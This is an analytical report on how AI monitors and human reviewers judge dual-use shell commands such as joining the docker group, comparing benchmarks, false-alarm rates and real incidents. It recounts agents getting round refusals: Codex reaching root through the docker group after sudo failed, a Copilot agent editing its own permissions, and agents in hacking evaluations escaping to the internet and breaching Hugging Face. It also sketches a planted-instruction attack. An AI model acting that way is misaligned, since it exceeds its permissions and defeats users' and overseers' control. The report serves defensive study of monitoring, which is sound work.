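The second benchmark gives clearer evidence about dangers that don't appear in the command's text. In 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless twins. Caper blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins.

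When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's model the conversation but not the observed effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The model had become more likely to block the tools but could not distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones.

Package installation scripts present the same difficulty, and running an installation in an isolated copy of the machine first might reveal what they do. This would probably help less with the docker group, because the report from that run could show that a line in the machine's list of groups had changed, but the model would still have to recognize what that line allows.

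### Testing the monitor apart from the agent

A better measurement would put the dangerous command to the monitor directly, whether or not an agent happened to propose it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, do this for agents that handle tasks such as banking. At each point in a task, Ajar offers the monitor some calls that the task needs and others that it doesn't. It then calculates how much unnecessary privilege the monitor leaves open:

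leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded calls offered

The weights are 1, 3, 9 and 27. An unnecessary look at the user's own data counts as 1, and an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money counts as 27. Ajar also reports the share of necessary calls that the monitor allowed.

Sharma and colleagues applied the method to five defences, including auto mode, and found that the usual scores didn't predict leakage. Two of the defences had almost the same leakage, yet one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. The tests don't include shell commands. A version that did could show the monitor a command that adds a user to the docker group, first when the agent is supposed to be fixing a failing test, and again after the developer has asked for the user to be added.

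### Spelling out the boundary

Clearer rules led to large gains in a test of other monitors, although Anthropic's difficulty with consent might suggest that better wording can't help much. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that return a probability for each rule instead of writing text. Beno works at Agent Approve, which makes a tool for controlling coding agents. The test used 2,643 synthetic agent actions. GPT-6 wrote and labelled them, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels.

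At first, each rule was a single sentence. Beno then added examples of what the rule covers and counterexamples of what it doesn't. For a model called Jev 1.14, detection of dangerous properties rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Detection improved for all 23 models in that comparison, and false alarms fell for 21 of them.

The stronger models' detection improved nearly as much when Beno replaced the names of commands and programs in the examples with general descriptions. This suggests that the models could already interpret the commands but needed instructions on which ones to flag. For the docker group, a rule could state that membership counts as administrator access, and that a request to make Docker more convenient doesn't by itself authorize that access. Such a rule might also help auto mode's monitor, although the monitor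 would still have to infer what each developer meant.

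## How human reviewers perform on the same decision

A monitor that misses some dangerous commands may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic made this argument when it turned auto mode on by default, and its main evidence was an experiment in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. No published study of human reviewers isolates privilege escalation, but several include closely related commands.

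### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave auto mode the same commands.

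The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Since both judged every command, their verdicts can be paired. Anthropic reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
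| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both sides judged the same commands, so neither had an easier set. If they were equally good, their 806 disagreements would split roughly in half. The actual split was 800 to 6, which is far too lopsided to be due to chance.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

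Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used a few dozen and repeated them across testers, the 89% depends on a few dozen judgments and is less certain than the large sample suggests. This problem affects the human figure less, because each decision came from a different person.

The experiment also doesn't compare false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate comes from different data.

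### Fatigue and inattention

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop could be due to fatigue, which is the obvious explanation, but testers who got past 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

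In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers over time as they repeatedly checked code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about everything. However, the agents' code may have improved, and reviewing code is a different job from approving commands.

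Fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' poor result, since they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving, so a developer protecting a real machine would probably do better than 13.6%, though nobody has measured by how much. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product just before making it the default, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

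In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how paid testers typically behave, not how well a careful reviewer can do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Approval rates and blanket permissions

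Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates cover all prompts, so they don't show how often users miss dangerous commands. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if one in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all prompts.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's proposed plans. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design.

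Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts that ask them to approve shell commands. Anthropic reports that about half of command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had one covering a whole interpreter, but does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

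Without a monitor, some users' agents would often run commands with no review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

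Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when something visibly goes wrong. It is much less useful for a command that adds a user to the docker group, because the command finishes in a moment and changes almost nothing on screen.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode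 leads to harm overall.

### The Scale X browser game

People do much better when they are looking for danger. Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduces a browser game in which the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. Players lose points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 runs and found that the average player missed one threat in three.

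Privilege escalation has no category of its own in the game, but three of the four categories have something in common with it:

| Category | Examples | Miss rate | Nearest dual-use case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole disk, opening every file to everyone | 11.7% | None |
| Persistent changes | Planting a scheduled job, hijacking git's settings | 23.8% | Joining the docker group |
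| Data theft or running outside code | Contacting an unknown service, installing a package with a deceptive name | 33.4% | Installing a package |
| Going beyond the task | Reading cloud credentials | 35.0% | Using rights meant for another purpose |

Players missed persistent changes about twice as often as obviously destructive commands, and missed the last two categories about three times as often. These categories only loosely match dual-use commands. A planted scheduled job resembles docker group membership because both outlast the command, but the job is more suspicious, so players would probably miss the group change more than 23.8% of the time.

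Three commands that run a script defined in the project may be a better guide. Their names suggest ordinary jobs such as analysing or deploying the code, but the danger is in the script, as it is when a package contains an installation script. Players missed these commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the game's other data theft attacks. They missed the worst of the three 64.7% of the time, although the game displayed the malicious script just above the prompt. Showing people the relevant facts evidently doesn't help much if they look only at the command.

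The game measures false alarms, which were common. Players blocked 45% of requests to clear out old build files and 59% of requests to use a company's internal package source, both harmless. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

Players were almost evenly divided on a command that displays the user's shell settings file, with 45.9% approving it. Wauters accepts that the command is harmless for developers who keep no passwords or keys in that file. The right answer depends on what the file contains, which players could not tell from the command or the game.

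About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to expect them. They refused about 88% of the obviously destructive ones. Anthropic's testers each got a single dangerous command without warning and refused it 13.6% of the time. The commands and the people were different, but the size of the gap suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognized the danger if they had been looking for it. The game's time limit made the players' task harder, since a developer at work has more than a few seconds per command. But Wauters counts runs rather than people, so some players may have improved their results by learning the game's 37 threats.

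### What developers say about privileged commands

Developers say they are especially careful with commands that escalate privileges. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had the rule "You cannot sudo anything". They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or escalate privileges more closely than others, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access.

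If the developer follows it, that rule would stop the command that adds a user to the docker group, along with every system package installation. But like a rule-based checker that matches names, it would miss the Docker commands that follow.

Fewer than half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of 203 developers, which asked about seven kinds of action, including destructive or privileged commands. Depending on the kind of action, 21% to 36% of developers often approved it without close review, and 64% did so for at least one kind. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so for at least one kind.

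Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The data are all self-reported, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

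### A fair comparison on dual-use commands

Anthropic tested "clearly dangerous" commands, so its experiment provides little evidence about commands that developers have good reason to run. Auto mode's 89% rate would probably fall on dual-use commands, because they may not look alarming. The human rate is already much lower and can't fall as far, so the monitor's lead might shrink even if people do no better.

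A fair test could keep the best part of Anthropic's design, a single unexpected prompt in a long session. This would take many testers, because each supplies only one decision, but adding more dangerous prompts would put testers on their guard, as in the Scale X game. The testers should be developers working on their own projects, on machines with their usual setup.

A test of reviewers would have to show each command twice, once when the developer has knowingly asked for it and once when the task doesn't call for it, and score both decisions. Experienced administrators should agree beforehand on how to label each case, because approving a command isn't a miss if the developer understood it and wanted it.

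Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people wrongly allow or block an assistant's actions in a preregistered experiment, though not with shell commands or developers. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required.

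For another group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, but participants still approved them 46.1% of the time. They may sometimes have welcomed the extra help, since most approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, a monitor that recognizes a risky action and asks the user about it may not prevent it, and the same may be true of models that warn about a dual-use command instead of blocking it.

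After each session, researchers should also ask testers what the command could do. Some testers will have approved it without reading it, others will have read it without knowing that the docker group grants root-level access, and a few will have known and accepted the risk. Their approvals look identical, but the first group needs fewer prompts, the second needs a clearer explanation, and the third needs neither. Researchers could also ask the monitor the same question and record what information each reviewer had about the machine.

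For some package installations, neither a human reviewer nor a model monitor would have enough information to recognize an attack. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals the user's data. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but doubts that any version of it could prevent this. A developer who saw only the package's name in a permission prompt would also have little reason to refuse it.

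## Telling escalation apart from ordinary administration

CARE's published scores imply that it blocks every command containing the word sudo. Such a reviewer catches every escalation that goes through sudo, but it also stops an agent from using sudo to install a compiler or restart a web server. It is harder to allow ordinary uses like these while still blocking the rest.

### One command in three situations

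Suppose a developer asks an agent to start a project's containers. The agent tries, but her account doesn't have permission to use Docker, so it proposes a command that uses sudo to add her account to the docker group. The proposal is a normal one, since Docker lists this among its optional post-installation steps.

In the authorized case, the developer has written, "Add me to the docker group if you need to. I know that's as good as root." The laptop is hers, nobody else keeps files on it, and she can already run anything through sudo. She has knowingly accepted the risk, so a reviewer that blocks the command has raised a false alarm.

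In the overeager case, the user has written only "Get the containers running." Nobody has misled the agent, and joining the docker group does fix the error. But she needed Docker only for this project, and the agent set up lasting root-level access when it could have asked her to start the containers herself. This is worse on a server she shares with colleagues, because the access extends to their files too. Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example because it took the shared server for a disposable test machine.

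In the hostile case, an attacker has added a line to the project's setup notes telling readers to join the docker group, and has hidden a later build step that uses the membership to change files belonging to root. The agent reads the notes and proposes the same command as before. The notes may also look normal, because legitimate guides, such as Arm's, include the same step.

### Who can see the deciding facts

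Several facts would help to separate these cases, but no reviewer has all of them. The table applies what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their monitors to this example:

| Fact | Developer | Claude Code's monitor | Codex's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether she knows what membership allows | Yes | Only if she wrote it | Only if she wrote it |
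| Whether she can already run anything as root | Usually | Only if someone has described the setup | From earlier output or a read-only check |
| Whether Docker's service runs as root | If she checks | Only if someone has described the setup | From earlier output or a read-only check |
| Whether the machine is hers, shared or disposable | Yes | Only if someone has described the setup | Sometimes, from earlier output |
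| Who wrote the line in the setup notes | If she checks the file's history | No | It may see the line, but probably not its author |
| What later commands will do with the membership | No | No | No |

The monitor can tell escalation from ordinary administration mainly by checking what the user asked for. Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Even a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission. Under that rule, an unauthorized command should get the same verdict whether the agent was overeager or hostile, so the monitor doesn't need to determine the motive. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to justify withholding file contents from the monitor, since sending a user's secrets to an outside server goes against the user's wishes, whatever prompted the agent to try it. For the docker group,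 that reasoning works only if the monitor knows what membership allows.

Whether an agent was overeager or following planted instructions matters more after the command is blocked. An overeager agent can fall back on a narrower alternative. If the agent was following planted text, that text is still in its context, and the next attempt may be harder to recognize. Claude Code has a separate scanner that checks file contents and command output for attempts to hijack the agent, and warns the agent about them. A line recommending the docker group probably wouldn't trigger a warning, because many legitimate guides contain one.

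A request such as "Follow the setup guide and get the containers running" is harder to judge because the developer has approved a document she may not have read. Anthropic's standard for consent requires her message to describe the exact action, so the monitor should block the command. But it would then also block the same step from a legitimate guide. Docker advises that only trusted users should control its service. The developer has to decide whether an agent that takes instructions from project files counts as a trusted user, and her request doesn't show that she has.

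### A rule that fired on 33 harmful and 33 harmless sessions

In August 2026, an engineer who has an agent containment business published a test of a rule for detecting privilege escalation. The rule fired when an agent wrote to a system directory, ran a command such as sudo, or created a file that would keep a program running after the session. The test used SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of recorded agent sessions in which harmful sessions have harmless counterparts.

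The rule fired on 33 of 44 harmful sessions (75%) and 33 of 43 harmless ones (77%). It also fired on all 51 ordinary administrative commands in a separate check.

This rule and similar ones led the engineer's system to block 50.0% of the harmful sessions and 48.8% of the harmless ones. When the engineer reduced the weight of these rules, the false alarm rate fell to 4.7%, but the detection rate fell to 9.1%. The rules detected administration, and they caught harmful agents mainly because those agents also do administration.

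The engineer then looked for another signal in 40 sessions where the rule had fired, half of them harmful. The best of twelve usable measurements of the agents' behaviour had an AUC of 0.57. This means it would rank a random harmful session as more suspicious than a random harmless one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This tested fixed rules, not a language model. A monitor that compares an action with the user's request has information the rule didn't use. SLEIGHT-Bench also isn't about administrator rights, so a session may be harmful for reasons unrelated to its sudo command. With so few sessions, the true rates could be well over ten percentage points higher or lower than those measured. The engineer's business is another reason for caution, although these results count against the engineer's own system.

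In another experiment, the engineer gave the system a list of the tools each task required, so it could flag any departure from the list. False alarms fell from 41.7% to zero, but the share of harmful attempts that escaped detection rose from 25.9% to 100%, because all 54 could cause harm with permitted tools. A developer who permits Docker commands for a project would have the same problem, because an attack that needs only Docker commands would stay within that permission.

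### The price of a stricter setting

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, measured how many ordinary actions a stricter setting blocks. The system, published in April 2026, reviews an agent's actions in up to four stages:

1. A written policy allows or blocks the clearest cases.
2. A set of 37 patterns and a small text classifier look for known kinds of attack.
3. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges uncertain cases from the action alone.
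4. A person decides the cases that the model refers onward.

Fokou tested it on 280 attacks and 50 ordinary actions, such as installing libraries, building a project and starting its containers. The default setting blocked 277 attacks and none of the ordinary actions. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks, but also 18 of the 50 ordinary actions (36%).

Most of those false alarms are weak evidence about a language model's judgment, because the text classifier caused 14 of them, on actions such as writing files and sending email. The classifier was trained on malicious instructions aimed at language models, which look quite different from an agent's actions. By default, seven kinds of action skip the classifier and go to the language model.

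The language model caused the other four blocks. It received no conversation and no description of the task, and it blocked commands that it couldn't place in context. Fokou attributes these blocks to variation between runs rather than to the stricter setting, and warns that they may not recur. They still illustrate how a monitor may behave when it has to judge an administrative command without information about the command's purpose.

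The default setting raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary actions, but that result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 7%. The evidence is also weaker because Fokou added rules after early tests exposed gaps, and apparently used the same cases for the final results.

The 50 actions probably include no sudo commands either, because one of the blocking patterns covers sudo and the patterns blocked none of the 50. Like the mostly trivial harmless commands in Bergman's benchmark, this set is of little use for measuring false alarms during administration. It includes starting the containers, which is the developer's goal in the docker example, but probably not joining the group.

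Fokou wrote twelve deliberately ambiguous cases, including privilege escalation commands, to test the fourth stage. Seven of them were legitimate. Four cases reached the simulated person, and Fokou writes that the earlier stages "caught" the other eight, at least three of which must have been legitimate. If "caught" means blocked, those legitimate cases are false alarms, and the figure of zero false alarms doesn't include them.

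### Harm spread over several steps

In the hostile version of the docker example, the harm comes from a combination of steps that can each look routine. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) studied this kind of harm using models that are now several generations old. It split 50 harmful tasks, in categories such as fraud and harassment, into steps that looked harmless, which reduced the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 50% to 10%. Other models then acted as monitors and tried to infer the purpose from the steps. The best reached 86% accuracy, but adding unrelated harmless steps made accuracy much worse. More capable models weren't reliably better monitors.

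The figures are out of date, and the categories are far from Unix administration, but the difficulty remains. A monitor can judge a Docker command better if its record shows that the agent added the account to the docker group an hour earlier. If the agent did this last week, the account is still in the group, but the command that added it is probably in another session's record, which the monitor may no longer have.

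### Suspicion in long records

Giving the monitor a longer record doesn't necessarily solve this. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that long records can lead a monitor to treat harmless work as suspicious.

They used a simulated task in which an assistant reads a user's email and pays her debts to friends. In the malicious versions, the assistant might pay an address that was one letter off, or split a forbidden payment into smaller ones. Each had a harmless twin without the violation. Yang and colleagues padded the records with irrelevant searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads). Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated each record's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The measure of success was the gap between the average ratings:

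suspicion gap = average rating of malicious records − average rating of harmless records

A gap of zero means that the two groups have the same average rating. In records longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records higher ratings than malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap almost disappeared above 50,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues then split the work between two models. One extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger without judging them, and the other rated only the ledger. For most kinds of violation, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points in the longest records.

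Some of that improvement may have come from better instructions. Under the standard monitor's instructions, actions without explicit authorization were not suspicious, even though one kind of violation was spending from a budget the user had ruled out. The ledger model had separate instructions for each kind of violation. Yang and colleagues also tested only bank transfers, and newer models may handle long records better.

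In the docker group example, a ledger could record what the developer asked for, which groups her account belongs to, and when it joined them. The monitor would then have the useful history without having to read everything else. Someone would still have to decide in advance which facts matter.

### When breaking in is the assigned task

Escalation is hardest to tell apart from ordinary administration in tests of hacking ability, where gaining root may be the agent's task. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations.

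AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because data was leaving through the anonymity network Tor. In a technical report quoted by the engineer behind the 33-to-33 test, AISI explains that live monitoring of such evaluations is difficult because expected and unauthorized behaviour can both involve offensive operations and may be hard to tell apart reliably.

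AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had introduced real-time monitoring and tightened its controls on internet access, and that it could resume most evaluations.

Those network controls can separate some cases that look alike to a monitor. The destination address often shows whether an attack targets the simulated network, as the test intends, or a real company. The docker example offers no similar clue, because the command changes the same group on the same machine whether the developer or an attacker wanted it.

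### Nine real alarms and 400 false ones

In everyday work, dangerous commands are probably much rarer than in any of these tests. Suppose that agents propose 100,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches 89% of the dangerous commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' tool calls:

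real alarms = 10 × 0.89 ≈ 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400

share of alarms that are real = 8.9 ÷ (8.9 + 400) ≈ 2.2%

If 10 of every 100,000 commands were dangerous, about one alarm in 46 would be real. If 450 were dangerous, about half of the alarms would be real. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for Claude Code, because the 10 in 100,000 is an assumption and the two rates used in the calculation come from tests run months apart on different commands.

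With only 10 dangerous commands, better detection would barely help, because a monitor that caught all of them would still raise 400 false alarms. For real alarms to equal false ones, the monitor could block only about one in 11,000 harmless commands.

The engineer's rules are an extreme case. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of AISI's runs. If the same share of sessions were harmful, a block under the original rules would raise the probability that a session was harmful from 8.2% to only 8.4%.

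The false alarms may also be concentrated in administrative work. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 commands are harmless administration and all 400 false alarms fall on them. The monitor would then block 40% of harmless administration while its overall false-positive rate stayed at 0.4%. The real distribution is probably less extreme.

The same arithmetic weakens one piece of Anthropic's evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate work, which is that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure if its sessions are about that long.

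In Claude Code, 400 false alarms across 100,000 commands may be tolerable because most of them just make the agent try again. Interrupting a developer 400 times would be much worse. An occasional unnecessary question seems acceptable before adding someone to the docker group, because people rarely join the group and the membership lasts. Asking before every package installation would be much harder to justify.

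## Incidents and usage records from real machines

The rate of 10 dangerous commands in 100,000 was an assumption, because no public record seems to give the real rate. Reports from real machines are the closest substitute. In the best-known case, from May 2026, Codex was refused administrator rights and then got them through its user's membership in the docker group. Two AI-driven break-ins, in May and July, also involved privilege escalation. A security company has also counted the commands that coding agents request on its customers' machines.

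None of the public accounts of these three incidents describes a monitor reviewing the commands, so they can't show how often monitors miss an escalation. They are still evidence about what agents do and how much a reviewer would have to read.

### Codex and the docker group

A user posted a screenshot on X, and the story reached a wider audience when thunderbong posted *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC* to Hacker News.

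A blog post, *Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents*, gives a fuller account. Codex needed administrator rights for part of its task, so it tried sudo and then run0, a newer program with a similar purpose, but neither granted them. Codex then found that the user belonged to the docker group and used the Docker service to overwrite a live system configuration with a backup copy.

According to the blog, the user later asked how Codex had managed this. Codex replied that "sudo was unavailable, but I had access to the docker group", which it described as equivalent to root access. A model can make up a plausible explanation afterwards, but this action itself required knowledge of what the docker group allows. If the account is accurate, a model in everyday use in mid-2026 had that knowledge and applied it without a list of dangers to look for. A monitor built on a similar model would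 presumably have it too, but might not apply it when reviewing a routine request.

Shahin, in *What Codex's 'sudo workaround' actually means for production agents*, instead writes that Codex added itself to the group. That is hard to believe, because joining the group requires the administrator rights that Codex had just failed to get. The blog's version, in which the user was already a member, makes more sense.

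It isn't clear what the user had asked Codex to do, which SonOfLilit, a commenter in thunderbong's thread, called the interesting question. If the user had asked it to restore the configuration from a backup, then overwriting the file was part of the task and only the method is in doubt. If Codex was debugging something and replaced a protected file on its own initiative, the user almost certainly hadn't agreed to that. The blog mentions a "system debugging or automation task", which is vague enough to be a guess. Another commenter called the story fake because the user hadn't published the full log. That is a weak reason to dismiss it, though a screenshot is weak evidence too.

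It is also unclear whether a person or a model reviewed the command. A commenter called nialse wrote that the incident depended on "yolo mode", slang for running an agent with approvals switched off. The commenter gave no source, but the claim is likely true. OpenAI's documentation describes a full-access mode, which removes the sandbox, and an approval setting called "never", under which Codex doesn't stop to ask. If approvals were off, no reviewer checked the command. Under the other settings, approval requests go to the user by default, or to the reviewer model if the user has chosen it. Inside the default sandbox, Codex would probably have needed permission to reach the Docker service, and a user who had read that request would have been less surprised by the result.

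### What a reviewer would have had to go on

This command should have been easier to judge than one that adds a user to the docker group, because its text showed that it gave a container write access to the machine's own system configuration. CARE's rule for Docker commands checks for this kind of access. A rule against sudo would have stopped only the first attempt, which the machine blocked anyway.

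The order of the commands was another clue. An attempt to use sudo, followed by a Docker command that changes system files, looks like a workaround even if each command has an innocent explanation. Codex's monitor receives command output, so its input could have shown that the sudo command failed. Claude Code's monitor would have received the sudo command but not its output. Either monitor would still have had to decide whether the user's request covered the change.

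Shahin, who is building a product that enforces rules on agents, proposes a policy that bars the agent from changing group memberships, installing packages or raising its own user ID. He argues that this would have stopped Codex without anyone having to know about the docker group in advance, but by the blog's account it probably wouldn't have. Codex didn't need to change a group or install a package, and its own processes could keep the user's ordinary ID while the Docker service did the work.

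### Known feature or broken boundary

Shahin describes the Hacker News commenters as roughly evenly split. One side saw the story as being about Docker. Several pointed out that the docker group's power has long been known and that the installation instructions warn about it. nicoburns wanted restrictions on Docker instead of on the models. CSMastermind was glad of the help and didn't want anyone to weaken the models.

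The blog post also blames Docker for a design it calls insecure by default. That is only partly fair, because Docker lets users decide whether to join the group. But users may not understand that choice. One commenter had worked with senior engineers who read the warning and still assumed containers would keep them safe.

The other side thought Docker was irrelevant. A commenter called causal wrote that a security hole "should not be seen as permission to exploit". Retr0id observed that a typical developer's Linux machine has many ways to get root, and that an agent shouldn't use any of them unprompted.

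Much of this depends on what a refusal from sudo means. Shahin interprets the missing sudo rights as an implicit instruction from the user not to use root. But sudo can also refuse because nobody is there to type a password, and some developers see little difference between sudo access and docker group membership. One of them, jon-wood, keeps his account in the docker group because it can already use sudo and everything he values is in his home directory. A refusal on his machine wouldn't necessarily mean that he objected to root access.

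An agent usually can't tell which kind of user it is working for, so it has good reason to ask. In another comment, kccqzy describes starting a job more than ten years ago where the manager had forgotten to grant sudo access to a shared server. He got it through Docker, much the same route Codex used, but nobody would call it a breach because the manager had first said he could.

The best objection came from fooker, who argued that stopping to ask works with one agent but not with a thousand on the same project. That is true of routine commands but much less convincing for root access, which few development tasks should need.

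The disagreement also matters for tests of monitors, because a benchmark that reports a single miss rate has to take one side.

Other people in the thread described similar behaviour. One had seen reasoning text, apparently from GitHub's Copilot, in which the agent wrote that the user had "forgotten" to grant access to a folder and that it had therefore changed its own configuration to allow access. When another user's copy of Claude was refused permission to upload a change, it tried a different login it found on the machine. That attempt failed because the second login had read-only access, so nobody had to judge the command for it to be blocked.

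Only nialse described a case that might involve a monitor. He wrote that "automatic approval" had let Codex fetch data he had deliberately kept in a distant folder, after Codex came across a single reference to it. He didn't say whether a reviewer model had approved this or a setting had allowed it, and reading a file isn't necessarily privilege escalation.

### Two AI-driven break-ins

On May 29, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an intruder breaking in through a known flaw in marimo, a program for interactive Python notebooks. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that a language model was driving the attack. The intruder started inside a container, searched for ways out and found it could reach the Docker service. It used the service to get root access to the host machine and read the host's password hashes and private keys. It also used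 a credential from the container to copy database passwords and other secrets from the surrounding cluster of machines.

Sysdig identified the attacker as an AI from behavior that had little to do with the escalation. The intruder acted on a marker planted in an error message, which a person would have skipped. It also tested its delivery method with throwaway text before using it, and put labels between results so that the model could separate them. The planted marker suggests that Sysdig had prepared the system to study intruders. If so, nobody had to notice the escalation among ordinary work. Clark, whose company sells detection methods for these techniques, adds that such methods already exist.

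Finding an opening like this no longer takes a skilled human attacker. In SandboxEscapeBench, a 2026 benchmark of container escapes, language models found and exploited planted weaknesses, including misconfigurations.

A monitor like those in Claude Code or Codex would not have helped against this intruder, because the attacker ran the agent and had no reason to install one. The defender's chance to stop it was to block the container's access to the Docker service. An attacker who takes over a coding agent in a docker group member's session already has the Docker access that this intruder had to look for.

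The second break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced and without the safety classifiers used in its products. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026), written by the company's president, retells the incident. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet and escalated their privileges inside OpenAI's research environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers, and escalated privileges again in the system that manages its containers. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

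Docker's article explains why reviewing the intrusion's actions one at a time would have been difficult. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of them over four and a half days. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 147 hours to review them all, or 52 hours to review the roughly 6,280 groups into which Hugging Face sorted them. The article doesn't explain how anyone first noticed the intrusion.

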